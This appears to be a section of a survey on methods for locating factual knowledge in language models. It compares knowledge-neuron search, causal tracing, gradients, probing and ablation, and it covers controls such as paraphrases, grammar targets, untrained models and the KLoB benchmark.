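In a control experiment, only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Swapping and retraining nearly always ranked one of these layers first. Gradients and probing did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov caution that swapping and retraining had an advantage, because both change whole layers and the control also confined the learning of wrong labels to whole layers.

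When every layer was trainable, the swapping and retraining results agreed strongly, and the gradient results agreed with both fairly well. Probing gave more weight to deeper layers, and its layer scores correlated only weakly with those from the other methods. All the methods still suggested that memorization is spread over many layers. In most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer made the model forget less than 15% of the wrong labels.

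The agreement between gradients and swapping is arguably more informative than the stronger agreement between swapping and retraining, because swapping and retraining are close variants of the same intervention. Probing may differ from swapping because it identifies where the wrong label becomes readable, while swapping shows where a change can still prevent it.

Dankers and Titov also summarized each method's results for a task with a centre of gravity, Σ α_i i, where α_i is layer i's share of the total score. Probing agreed moderately with swapping and retraining on these centres, and better than it did on single layers. But correlating the centres only tests whether two methods put the tasks in a similar order. If one method always placed the centre two layers deeper than the other, the correlation would still be 1. The centre also doesn't show how spread out the memory is. Equal weight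 on layers 1 and 12 gives a centre of 6.5, and so does equal weight on layers 6 and 7.

### Letting methods vote

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) scored each method by its agreement with the others. They compared six ways of finding neurons linked to linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech, in BERT and two similar models. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in a layer's hidden state, not FFN neurons. Since nobody knows which neurons are correct, they assumed that neurons found by several methods are more informative than the rest.

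Their first score, AvgOverlap, is a method's average Jaccard index with the others. If S_i is the selection of method i and there are M methods,

AvgOverlap(i) = (1/(M − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} J(S_i, S_j)

NeuronVote also depends on how each method orders the neurons. Each method gives s − r points to the neuron it ranks r-th among its top s. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and a method's score is the Jaccard index between this list and the method's own selection. The table shows averages for BERT over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

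| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average activation ("Probeless") | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear classifier, L1 and L2 penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear classifier, L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Linear classifier, L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Match between high activation and the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random selection | 0.021 | 0.021 |

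Random selection scores almost exactly what the chance formula gives for these budgets (0.020). The overlap of more than 60% in top neurons that Fan and colleagues emphasize for the best methods holds only for the closest pairs.

Similar methods can form a "lobby" in the vote, a serious flaw that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose four of five methods return the same 20 wrong neurons because they share a mistaken assumption, while the fifth returns 20 correct ones. Each of the four gets an AvgOverlap of 0.75, and the correct method gets 0. Adding another variant of the majority's method would raise the majority's scores to 0.8 without adding any evidence.

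Three of the six methods in the table are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalties. Fan and colleagues point out that the winning method isn't a classifier, so similar design can't explain all of the agreement. But all six methods use the same activations and concept labels, and none tests whether the model uses the neurons. Their agreement can therefore support a claim that the neurons represent a concept, but not that they affect the model's behavior.

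Averaging scores within each family of methods before averaging across families can reduce the influence of a large group of similar methods. Training-data attribution methods seem to form such families. When Schoenegger and Roth predicted one method's pairwise rankings from another's scores, accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, such as the gradient-based methods. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods that compare wording and methods that compare text embeddings.

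### When agreement is expected

Agreement is weaker evidence if two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each pick one of ten layers. Each picks the right layer half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent and they agree, the layer they agree on is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the second method reproduces the first one's answer half the time and is independent of it otherwise. The methods agree much more often, but the layer they agree on is right only 59% of the time.

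Shared gradients can cause this kind of dependence. If attribution patching ranks components in the same order as the intervention it estimates, this mainly shows that the estimate was good. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses attribution patching to find neurons for different tasks, cites the method's strong results on the MIB benchmark as confirmation that it approximates interventions well. But edge attribution patching outscored exact patching in several of the benchmark's tests, so a good score doesn't show that attribution patching and exact patching give similar results.

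Methods can also share a reference state. In the comparison on LLaDA and Dream, gradient attribution and knockout both use zero as the reference state and log-probability as the target quantity. If zeroing an FFN's output disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the fact, both scores can rise together. Causal tracing uses noise and probability instead, so its agreement with either method is better evidence. Sometimes one method is part of the other. IA-Neurons takes its neurons from the neuron attribution method that Yu and colleagues compared it with.

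Other shared choices, such as using a single wording of a fact or searching only the feed-forward networks, are harder to notice because they apply to the whole comparison.

### How to read agreement and disagreement

Agreement between methods means most when they have little in common, but disagreement is easiest to interpret when they differ in only one respect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which concerns scores for input features, argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the quantity they explain, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and the way they perturb the input. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail.

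Random variation can also cause disagreement, so each method should be compared with itself across runs. The neuron masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained with different seeds had a Jaccard index of only 0.34 to 0.44 with each other. If such a mask has an index of 0.3 with the neurons selected by integrated gradients, much of the disagreement may come from the seeds.

A stable method isn't necessarily a good one. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1 8B by average activation and got almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128 (ρ = 0.994). Setting the lowest-scoring 30% of rows to zero should have done little harm, but it raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000. With integrated gradients, whose ranking was less stable, perplexity was 98.

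| Result | Possible explanation | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closely related methods select the same neurons | They share an error | Add a method with another reference state and no gradients |
| Very different methods select the same neurons | The neurons matter for the fact, or for all similar prompts | Compare the selections for different facts |
| Methods agree on layers but not on neurons | Several neurons can do the same job, or the methods only share a preference for those layers | Remove each selection, then both, and compare with random neurons from the same layers |
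| Methods disagree and use different settings | They measure different things | Match the settings one at a time |
| Methods disagree with matched settings | They treat interactions between neurons differently, or one is unreliable | Run ablation and restoration on the disputed neurons |

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the refusal experiments by Eswar and colleagues, the two methods selected few rows in common, yet zeroing either selection made models refuse far more requests involving hate or crime. Each selection was enough to change the behaviour, so neither is its only location.

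A broader conclusion may still hold when methods disagree on details. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched 17 models for neurons specific to English or Chinese, using activation multiplied by gradient. This method reliably located only the Chinese neurons, but a different attribution method reversed this result. The two methods agreed only on the weaker claim that most of the models have some language-specific neurons.

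## Controls that expose artefacts

Two methods can point to the same location because they share a flaw, so agreement alone can't rule out an *artefact*, a finding that comes from the method or its settings rather than from how the model handles the knowledge. Some controls change a detail that shouldn't affect the location, such as the wording of the prompt, and check that the location stays the same. Others change something that should affect it, such as the fact itself, and check that the location changes.

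### Different wordings of one fact

A method that locates a fact should return roughly the same place for every wording of it, but *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where causal tracing does not. The paper presents a tool for tracing and editing facts without writing code. The examples come from running causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and noting which of its 48 layers the trace pointed to.

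| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

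These examples come from a demonstration of the tool, not a systematic test. Benz and colleagues say that the variation needs closer study. The examples don't include repeated traces of the same wording, so part of the variation could come from the random noise that tracing adds to the subject.

A prompt's wording can also hint at the answer. In the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the model's ten most likely tokens at layer 3 and layer 2. This didn't happen in the third prompt, where "downtown" comes much earlier in the sentence. Benz and colleagues suspect that the early layers simply match "downtown" with "Seattle".

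Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested wordings on a much larger scale, with 27,610 facts from ParaRel and three models. For each fact, they located neurons separately for every wording and computed a consistency score:

CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for at least one wording)

They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. To check that the result didn't depend on one method, they used three: the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues, Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients, and their own group's AMIG. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent facts.

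| Model | Knowledge neurons | Sequential integrated gradients | AMIG | Inconsistent under all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama-3 8B | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

The conclusion held under each method. The methods still agreed to within five percentage points on every model when the cutoff was computed from the data instead of fixed at 0.1. But all three are versions of integrated gradients, so a weakness of that approach would affect all three sets of results.

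Only Enguehard's method needed much adaptation, because it scores the words of a sentence rather than neurons. Chen and colleagues describe only the version for words, with a padding token in place of the mask token for models such as GPT-2. They then apply a threshold to neuron scores without explaining how they adapted the method to score neurons. The obvious way would be to use each neuron's activation on the altered sentence as its reference state. That would make the method very similar to AMIG, and the second and third columns would nearly repeat each other.

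The consistency score also understates the overlap between wordings, because every neuron that appears for only one wording adds to the denominator. Suppose nine wordings, about the average in ParaRel, each return ten neurons, of which five are the same every time and five are unique to the wording. The score is 5/(5 + 9 × 5) = 0.1, so a fact can be at the cutoff even though half of the neurons returned for each wording recur in all of them. By the same calculation, the average score of 0.03 for inconsistent facts corresponds to about two recurring neurons out of ten, and a score of 0.2, typical of the consistent facts, corresponds to about seven. Many facts still have little overlap between wordings.

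Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. The table shows their results for inconsistent facts in Llama-3 8B. Higher scores mean more successful erasure.

| Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |
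| Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 9% |

For consistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had about as much effect on the other wordings (0.30) as on the original (0.28). Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact.

The neurons in the last row of the table, however, were selected by taking 0.7 times each neuron's average score over all wordings and subtracting 0.3 times the standard deviation. Erasing them affected the other wordings almost as much as erasing everything, with far less damage to the model. So even inconsistent facts seem to have neurons that matter for several wordings, and a search with one wording misses them. But the selection used the same wordings as the test, so the test is worth repeating with new ones.

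In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-J with 1,000 facts in five wordings each, four of them written by GPT-4o. Besides knowledge neurons and causal tracing, they tested knowledge circuits, a method that removes the connections that have little effect and keeps the rest. The last column of the table gives the overlap that random selection would produce in GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16,384 FFN neurons each.

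| Method | What it returns | Overlap between wordings | Overlap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge neurons | 15.3 neurons on average | 37.3% | 0.003% |
| Causal tracing | Three layers | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A set of connections | 7.2% | – |

Huang and colleagues consider all three results too low for a method that locates individual facts. But the first two, although similar, differ greatly relative to chance. Knowledge neurons overlap more than 10,000 times as much as random neurons would, while the layers found by causal tracing overlap only about three times as much as random layers would. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's introduction assigns different percentages to the methods and its list of limitations names GPT-2 as the model.

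Judging whether 37.3% is high or low also requires measuring the overlap between *different* facts, because a method that returned the same neurons for every fact would show perfect overlap across wordings.

### Targets that aren't facts

A method for locating facts should give a different result when there is no fact to locate. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They searched BERT for the neurons responsible for choosing the correct word in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" in place of "those" would be ungrammatical.

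The method located grammar as readily as facts. It found one neuron for singular and another for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that". Like the neurons found for facts, the grammar neurons were mostly in the top layers. They also scored in the same range on the method's measures of concentration.

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "these", "those", "both" and "several" became less likely. So did "scattered", although it can also precede a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to track which words usually occur with plural nouns, not the grammatical rule itself. Suppressing the number neurons also changed few answers. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

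Niu and colleagues conclude that FFNs store patterns of which words to produce in which context, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. This conclusion goes further than the control supports, since, as they also suggest, a model could use the same mechanism for grammar and for facts. But the result removes one argument for knowledge neurons. Finding a handful of high-scoring neurons in the top layers can't show that they store a fact if the same search also finds such neurons for the word "those".

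Niu and colleagues ran the same control on causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to find one site in the middle FFNs and another in the attention blocks near the top. With sentences that tested grammar instead of facts, the two sites were no longer distinguishable. Niu and colleagues found that many individual facts also lacked the two-site pattern, so its absence doesn't distinguish grammar from facts either.

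Changing only part of the target shows more precisely what the selected components do. If neurons found for "The capital of Ireland is" are also found for "*Ulysses* is set in the city of", they probably promote the word "Dublin". If they are found for "The capital of France is" instead, they probably respond to questions about capitals.

### Neurons that every prompt selects

Some neurons get high scores whatever the prompt is about. Balogh looked for them by repeating the knowledge-neuron search in the last FFN of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to the fixed group of 27 described in the previous section. Balogh calls this a routing group because its activity indicates whether the layer's output is likely to help or harm the prediction.

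Almost all of the overlap came from eight neurons in the group. Each was selected for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, and together they account for at least 6.4 of the 7.3. Requiring neurons to recur across paraphrases, as Dai and colleagues did, wouldn't remove them, because a neuron selected for every prompt is also selected for every paraphrase.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", and that the facts reach the layer from attention. If so, the method found neurons that strongly influence the answer, but not the place where the model stores it.

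A simpler explanation for the rise may be that the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The top 20 would then include neurons that work against the answer, and removing those should raise its probability. The evidence is also limited to 20 prompts and a single layer. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared hardly any neurons in BERT, so the problem may be much smaller in other models.

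The grammar results support the idea that some of these neurons are not specific to facts. Niu and colleagues also searched the smallest GPT-2 for neurons that make it choose "himself" over "herself", and found five. Three of them, numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer, are among the eight that Balogh found for nearly every factual prompt.

To detect neurons that are not specific to a fact, one can run the search on many unrelated prompts and count how often each neuron appears. Subtracting a neuron's average score over those prompts then leaves the part of its score that is specific to the fact. Deleting all shared neurons is riskier, because the model may need some of them to recall the fact.

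### Random components

Removing as many random components as a method located shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Huang and colleagues changed the activations of located neurons and of the same number of random ones, and counted how often the probability of the right answer moved in the expected direction.

| Change | Located neurons | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation doubled: probability rose | 85.1% | 72.3% |
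| Activation set to zero: probability fell | 72.4% | 82.6% |

Zeroing random neurons lowered the probability more often than zeroing the located neurons did. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual test of knowledge neurons proves little.

The comparison with random neurons shows that the direction of a change is a poor test, but the percentages don't measure how large the changes were. If zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability by 20 points in 72% of cases, while zeroing random ones lowered it by 0.01 points in 83%, the located neurons would be far more important despite scoring lower in the table.

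Chen and colleagues measured the relative change in probability when they suppressed or enhanced the neurons found for a wording. The effect on that wording was considerably larger than when they changed an equal number of random neurons. This control supports the claim that the neurons matter for that wording, even where the paraphrase test shows that they don't represent the fact.

Random neurons can also be too weak a baseline, as Balogh acknowledges for the overlap with the routing group. The comparison with chance treats every neuron as equally likely to appear in the top 20, but influential neurons are more likely to appear there. The overlap would be less striking against a baseline of equally influential neurons.

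### Untrained models

An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so it contains no facts. If a method highlights the middle layers of both, the pattern probably comes from the architecture or the method.

Balogh used an untrained GPT-2 as a control for the routing group. In the trained model, the two neurons in the group that fired together most consistently had a Jaccard index of 0.998, calculated over the tokens on which each was active. The highest value for the corresponding neurons in the untrained model was 0.53. The close coordination therefore comes from training. Balogh didn't apply the control to the location of facts, so it doesn't show whether knowledge-neuron scores would look different in an untrained model.

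Comparing a trained model with an untrained one requires looking at the pattern of scores rather than their size. An untrained model gives every token a tiny probability, so any score based on the answer's probability will also be tiny. Dividing each score by the total for its model makes the two sets of scores comparable.

A trained model that never learned the fact is a more demanding control, because its activations are normal and it differs mainly in the knowledge under study. In planting experiments, the model before planting serves as this control. Chang and colleagues could have run their five methods on each sentence both before and after planting it. A neuron that ranks high both times probably does so because of its general activity. Another control is to search the original model with an invented subject, such as a tower that doesn't exist. If causal tracing gives the same peak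 for the invented tower as for the Eiffel Tower, the peak reflects how the model processes names rather than how it recalls a fact.

### Seeds and samples

Repeating a search should also find the same location. Causal tracing draws new noise on each run, and learned masks start from a new random seed. A new seed can change the selection almost completely, as it did for the weight masks of Bayazit and colleagues. Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time for the same prompts, so testing its stability requires a new sample of prompts.

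Editing results also vary between samples of facts. When Chen and colleagues edited 100 random facts in Llama-3 8B and repeated this five times with new facts, their method averaged 0.41 on other wordings of the facts, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Editing the neurons found for a single wording averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The difference between the methods is large, but a single run could have made it look much larger or smaller.

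Huang and colleagues split datasets in half to test whether their method selected the same neurons each time. They averaged integrated-gradients scores over all the prompts in each half and selected the neurons with extreme averages. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two halves shared 96.4% of their neurons in Llama-2 7B. The neurons selected for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3%, so they conclude that a model's capabilities have a location but individual facts don't.

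But the comparison is uneven, because averages over hundreds of prompts vary less than scores from single prompts, whatever the neurons do. A fairer test would average the scores over many wordings of one fact and compare that with the average over a second set of wordings. It's also doubtful that the stable neurons correspond to capabilities. High agreement between two halves of a dataset shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it's little evidence of what is being measured. Two datasets for recognizing emotions and opinions in text shared 43% of their neurons, and one of them shared almost as many, 40%, with the maths problems.

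### Other reference states

Several of the neurons that Balogh found for nearly every fact are active on about 80% to 90% of all tokens. Repeating the search with each neuron's average activation as the reference state would show how many of them ranked highly because the original search used zero as the reference.

The results on different wordings do not seem to depend on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues used three methods that don't all use zero as the baseline, yet they found almost equal shares of inconsistent facts with each. For activation patching, by contrast, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the subject instead of adding noise to it could nearly flatten the peak in the middle layers.

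### The KLoB criteria

Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, turned some of these controls into a benchmark. They propose three criteria that a method for locating facts should meet:

- Consistency: it returns similar locations for different wordings of the same fact. The benchmark has 13,675 facts with three wordings each.
- Relevance: it returns more similar locations for related facts than for unrelated ones. Each of the 9,548 examples pairs a sentence such as "Soppressata was created in the country of" with a two-step question that depends on it, here the capital of that country.
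- Unbiasedness: its scores are more uniform when the input contains no fact. For this, the benchmark has 25,470 sentences of random words.

The first two criteria use a measure called relative similarity:

RSim = max(0, (S_cand − S_all) / (1 − S_all))

S_cand is the average overlap between locations that should match, such as those for three wordings of a fact. S_all is their average overlap with the locations for all other examples. S_all supplies the baseline missing from the paraphrase test by Huang and colleagues. If wordings of one fact share 37% of their neurons and unrelated prompts share 30%, RSim is 0.10. If unrelated prompts share only 1%, RSim is 0.36.

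A high RSim can still mislead. Suppose a method returns one fixed set of neurons for all questions about capitals, another for all questions about employers, and so on. It ignores the subject, but S_cand is 1, so RSim is also 1. Calculating S_all only over facts with the same relation would detect this. The test of relevance has a similar weakness, because both sentences in the example contain "Soppressata" and "created", and a method that responds to these words would pass.

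Unbiasedness compares the standard deviation (SD) of the scores for the two kinds of input:

RSD = max(0, 1 − SD_random / SD_factual)

RSD depends on the size of the scores. If the target quantity is the probability of the answer, and that probability is 60% on a factual sentence but 5% on random words, all the scores may shrink by a factor of 12. RSD is then 0.92, even if the ranking of the neurons is the same. Dividing the scores by their total first would prevent this. Random words also lack grammar, so a method that locates grammar instead of facts could still pass this control.

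KLoB includes only facts that Llama-2 7B could recall, so the facts may need to be filtered again for other models. It offers a way to compare methods but does not rank them, because Ju and colleagues report no results for any method.

### Taking one claim through the controls

Suppose causal tracing on GPT-2 XL suggests that the model's knowledge of the Space Needle's location is "in the middle FFNs". A testable version of this claim is that the FFNs in layers 13 to 22, at the subject's last token, affect the probability of "Seattle" more than FFNs elsewhere, because they help the model recall this fact. The checks that take the least effort come first.

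| Step | What to do | Result that defeats the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Repeat | Trace the same prompt with 20 new draws of noise | The peak often falls outside layers 13 to 22 |
| 2. Reword | Trace ten other wordings, without hints such as "downtown" | The peak falls outside these layers for most wordings |
| 3. Change the settings | Replace the subject instead of adding noise; use the logit difference; try smaller windows of layers | The peak appears under only one combination of settings |
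| 4. Remove the knowledge | Trace an untrained model, and an invented tower in the original model | The same peak appears in either case |
| 5. Change the components | Test FFN windows of equal size at other depths, and attention blocks in the same layers | Other components have an equal or larger effect |
| 6. Change the target | Trace the choice between "is" and "are" after the same subject | The peak is just as strong for grammar |
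| 7. Exchange the facts | Find neurons in these layers for the Space Needle, the Eiffel Tower and another fact about Seattle, and ablate each set | Neurons found for the other facts reduce the probability of "Seattle" after the Space Needle prompt just as much |

Researchers should define "often" or "most" before starting, for example by requiring at least eight of the ten wordings to peak inside the region.

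If any of the first three steps fails, there is no stable location to explain, and the later steps need not be run yet. If the peak is stable but also appears for the invented tower or for grammar, the middle FFNs may still process the subject, but the trace is no longer evidence that they recall the fact. If step 5 fails, the middle FFNs may still contribute to recall, but they are not the main location.

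Step 7 is necessary because thousands of facts could depend on the same ten layers. If the layers pass the first six steps, but ablating the Eiffel Tower's neurons damages the Space Needle fact as much as ablating its own neurons does, we can claim only that these layers help the model recall where landmarks are. If ablating the other Seattle fact's neurons does that much damage but ablating the Eiffel Tower's does not, the selection probably contains neurons that promote the word "Seattle".
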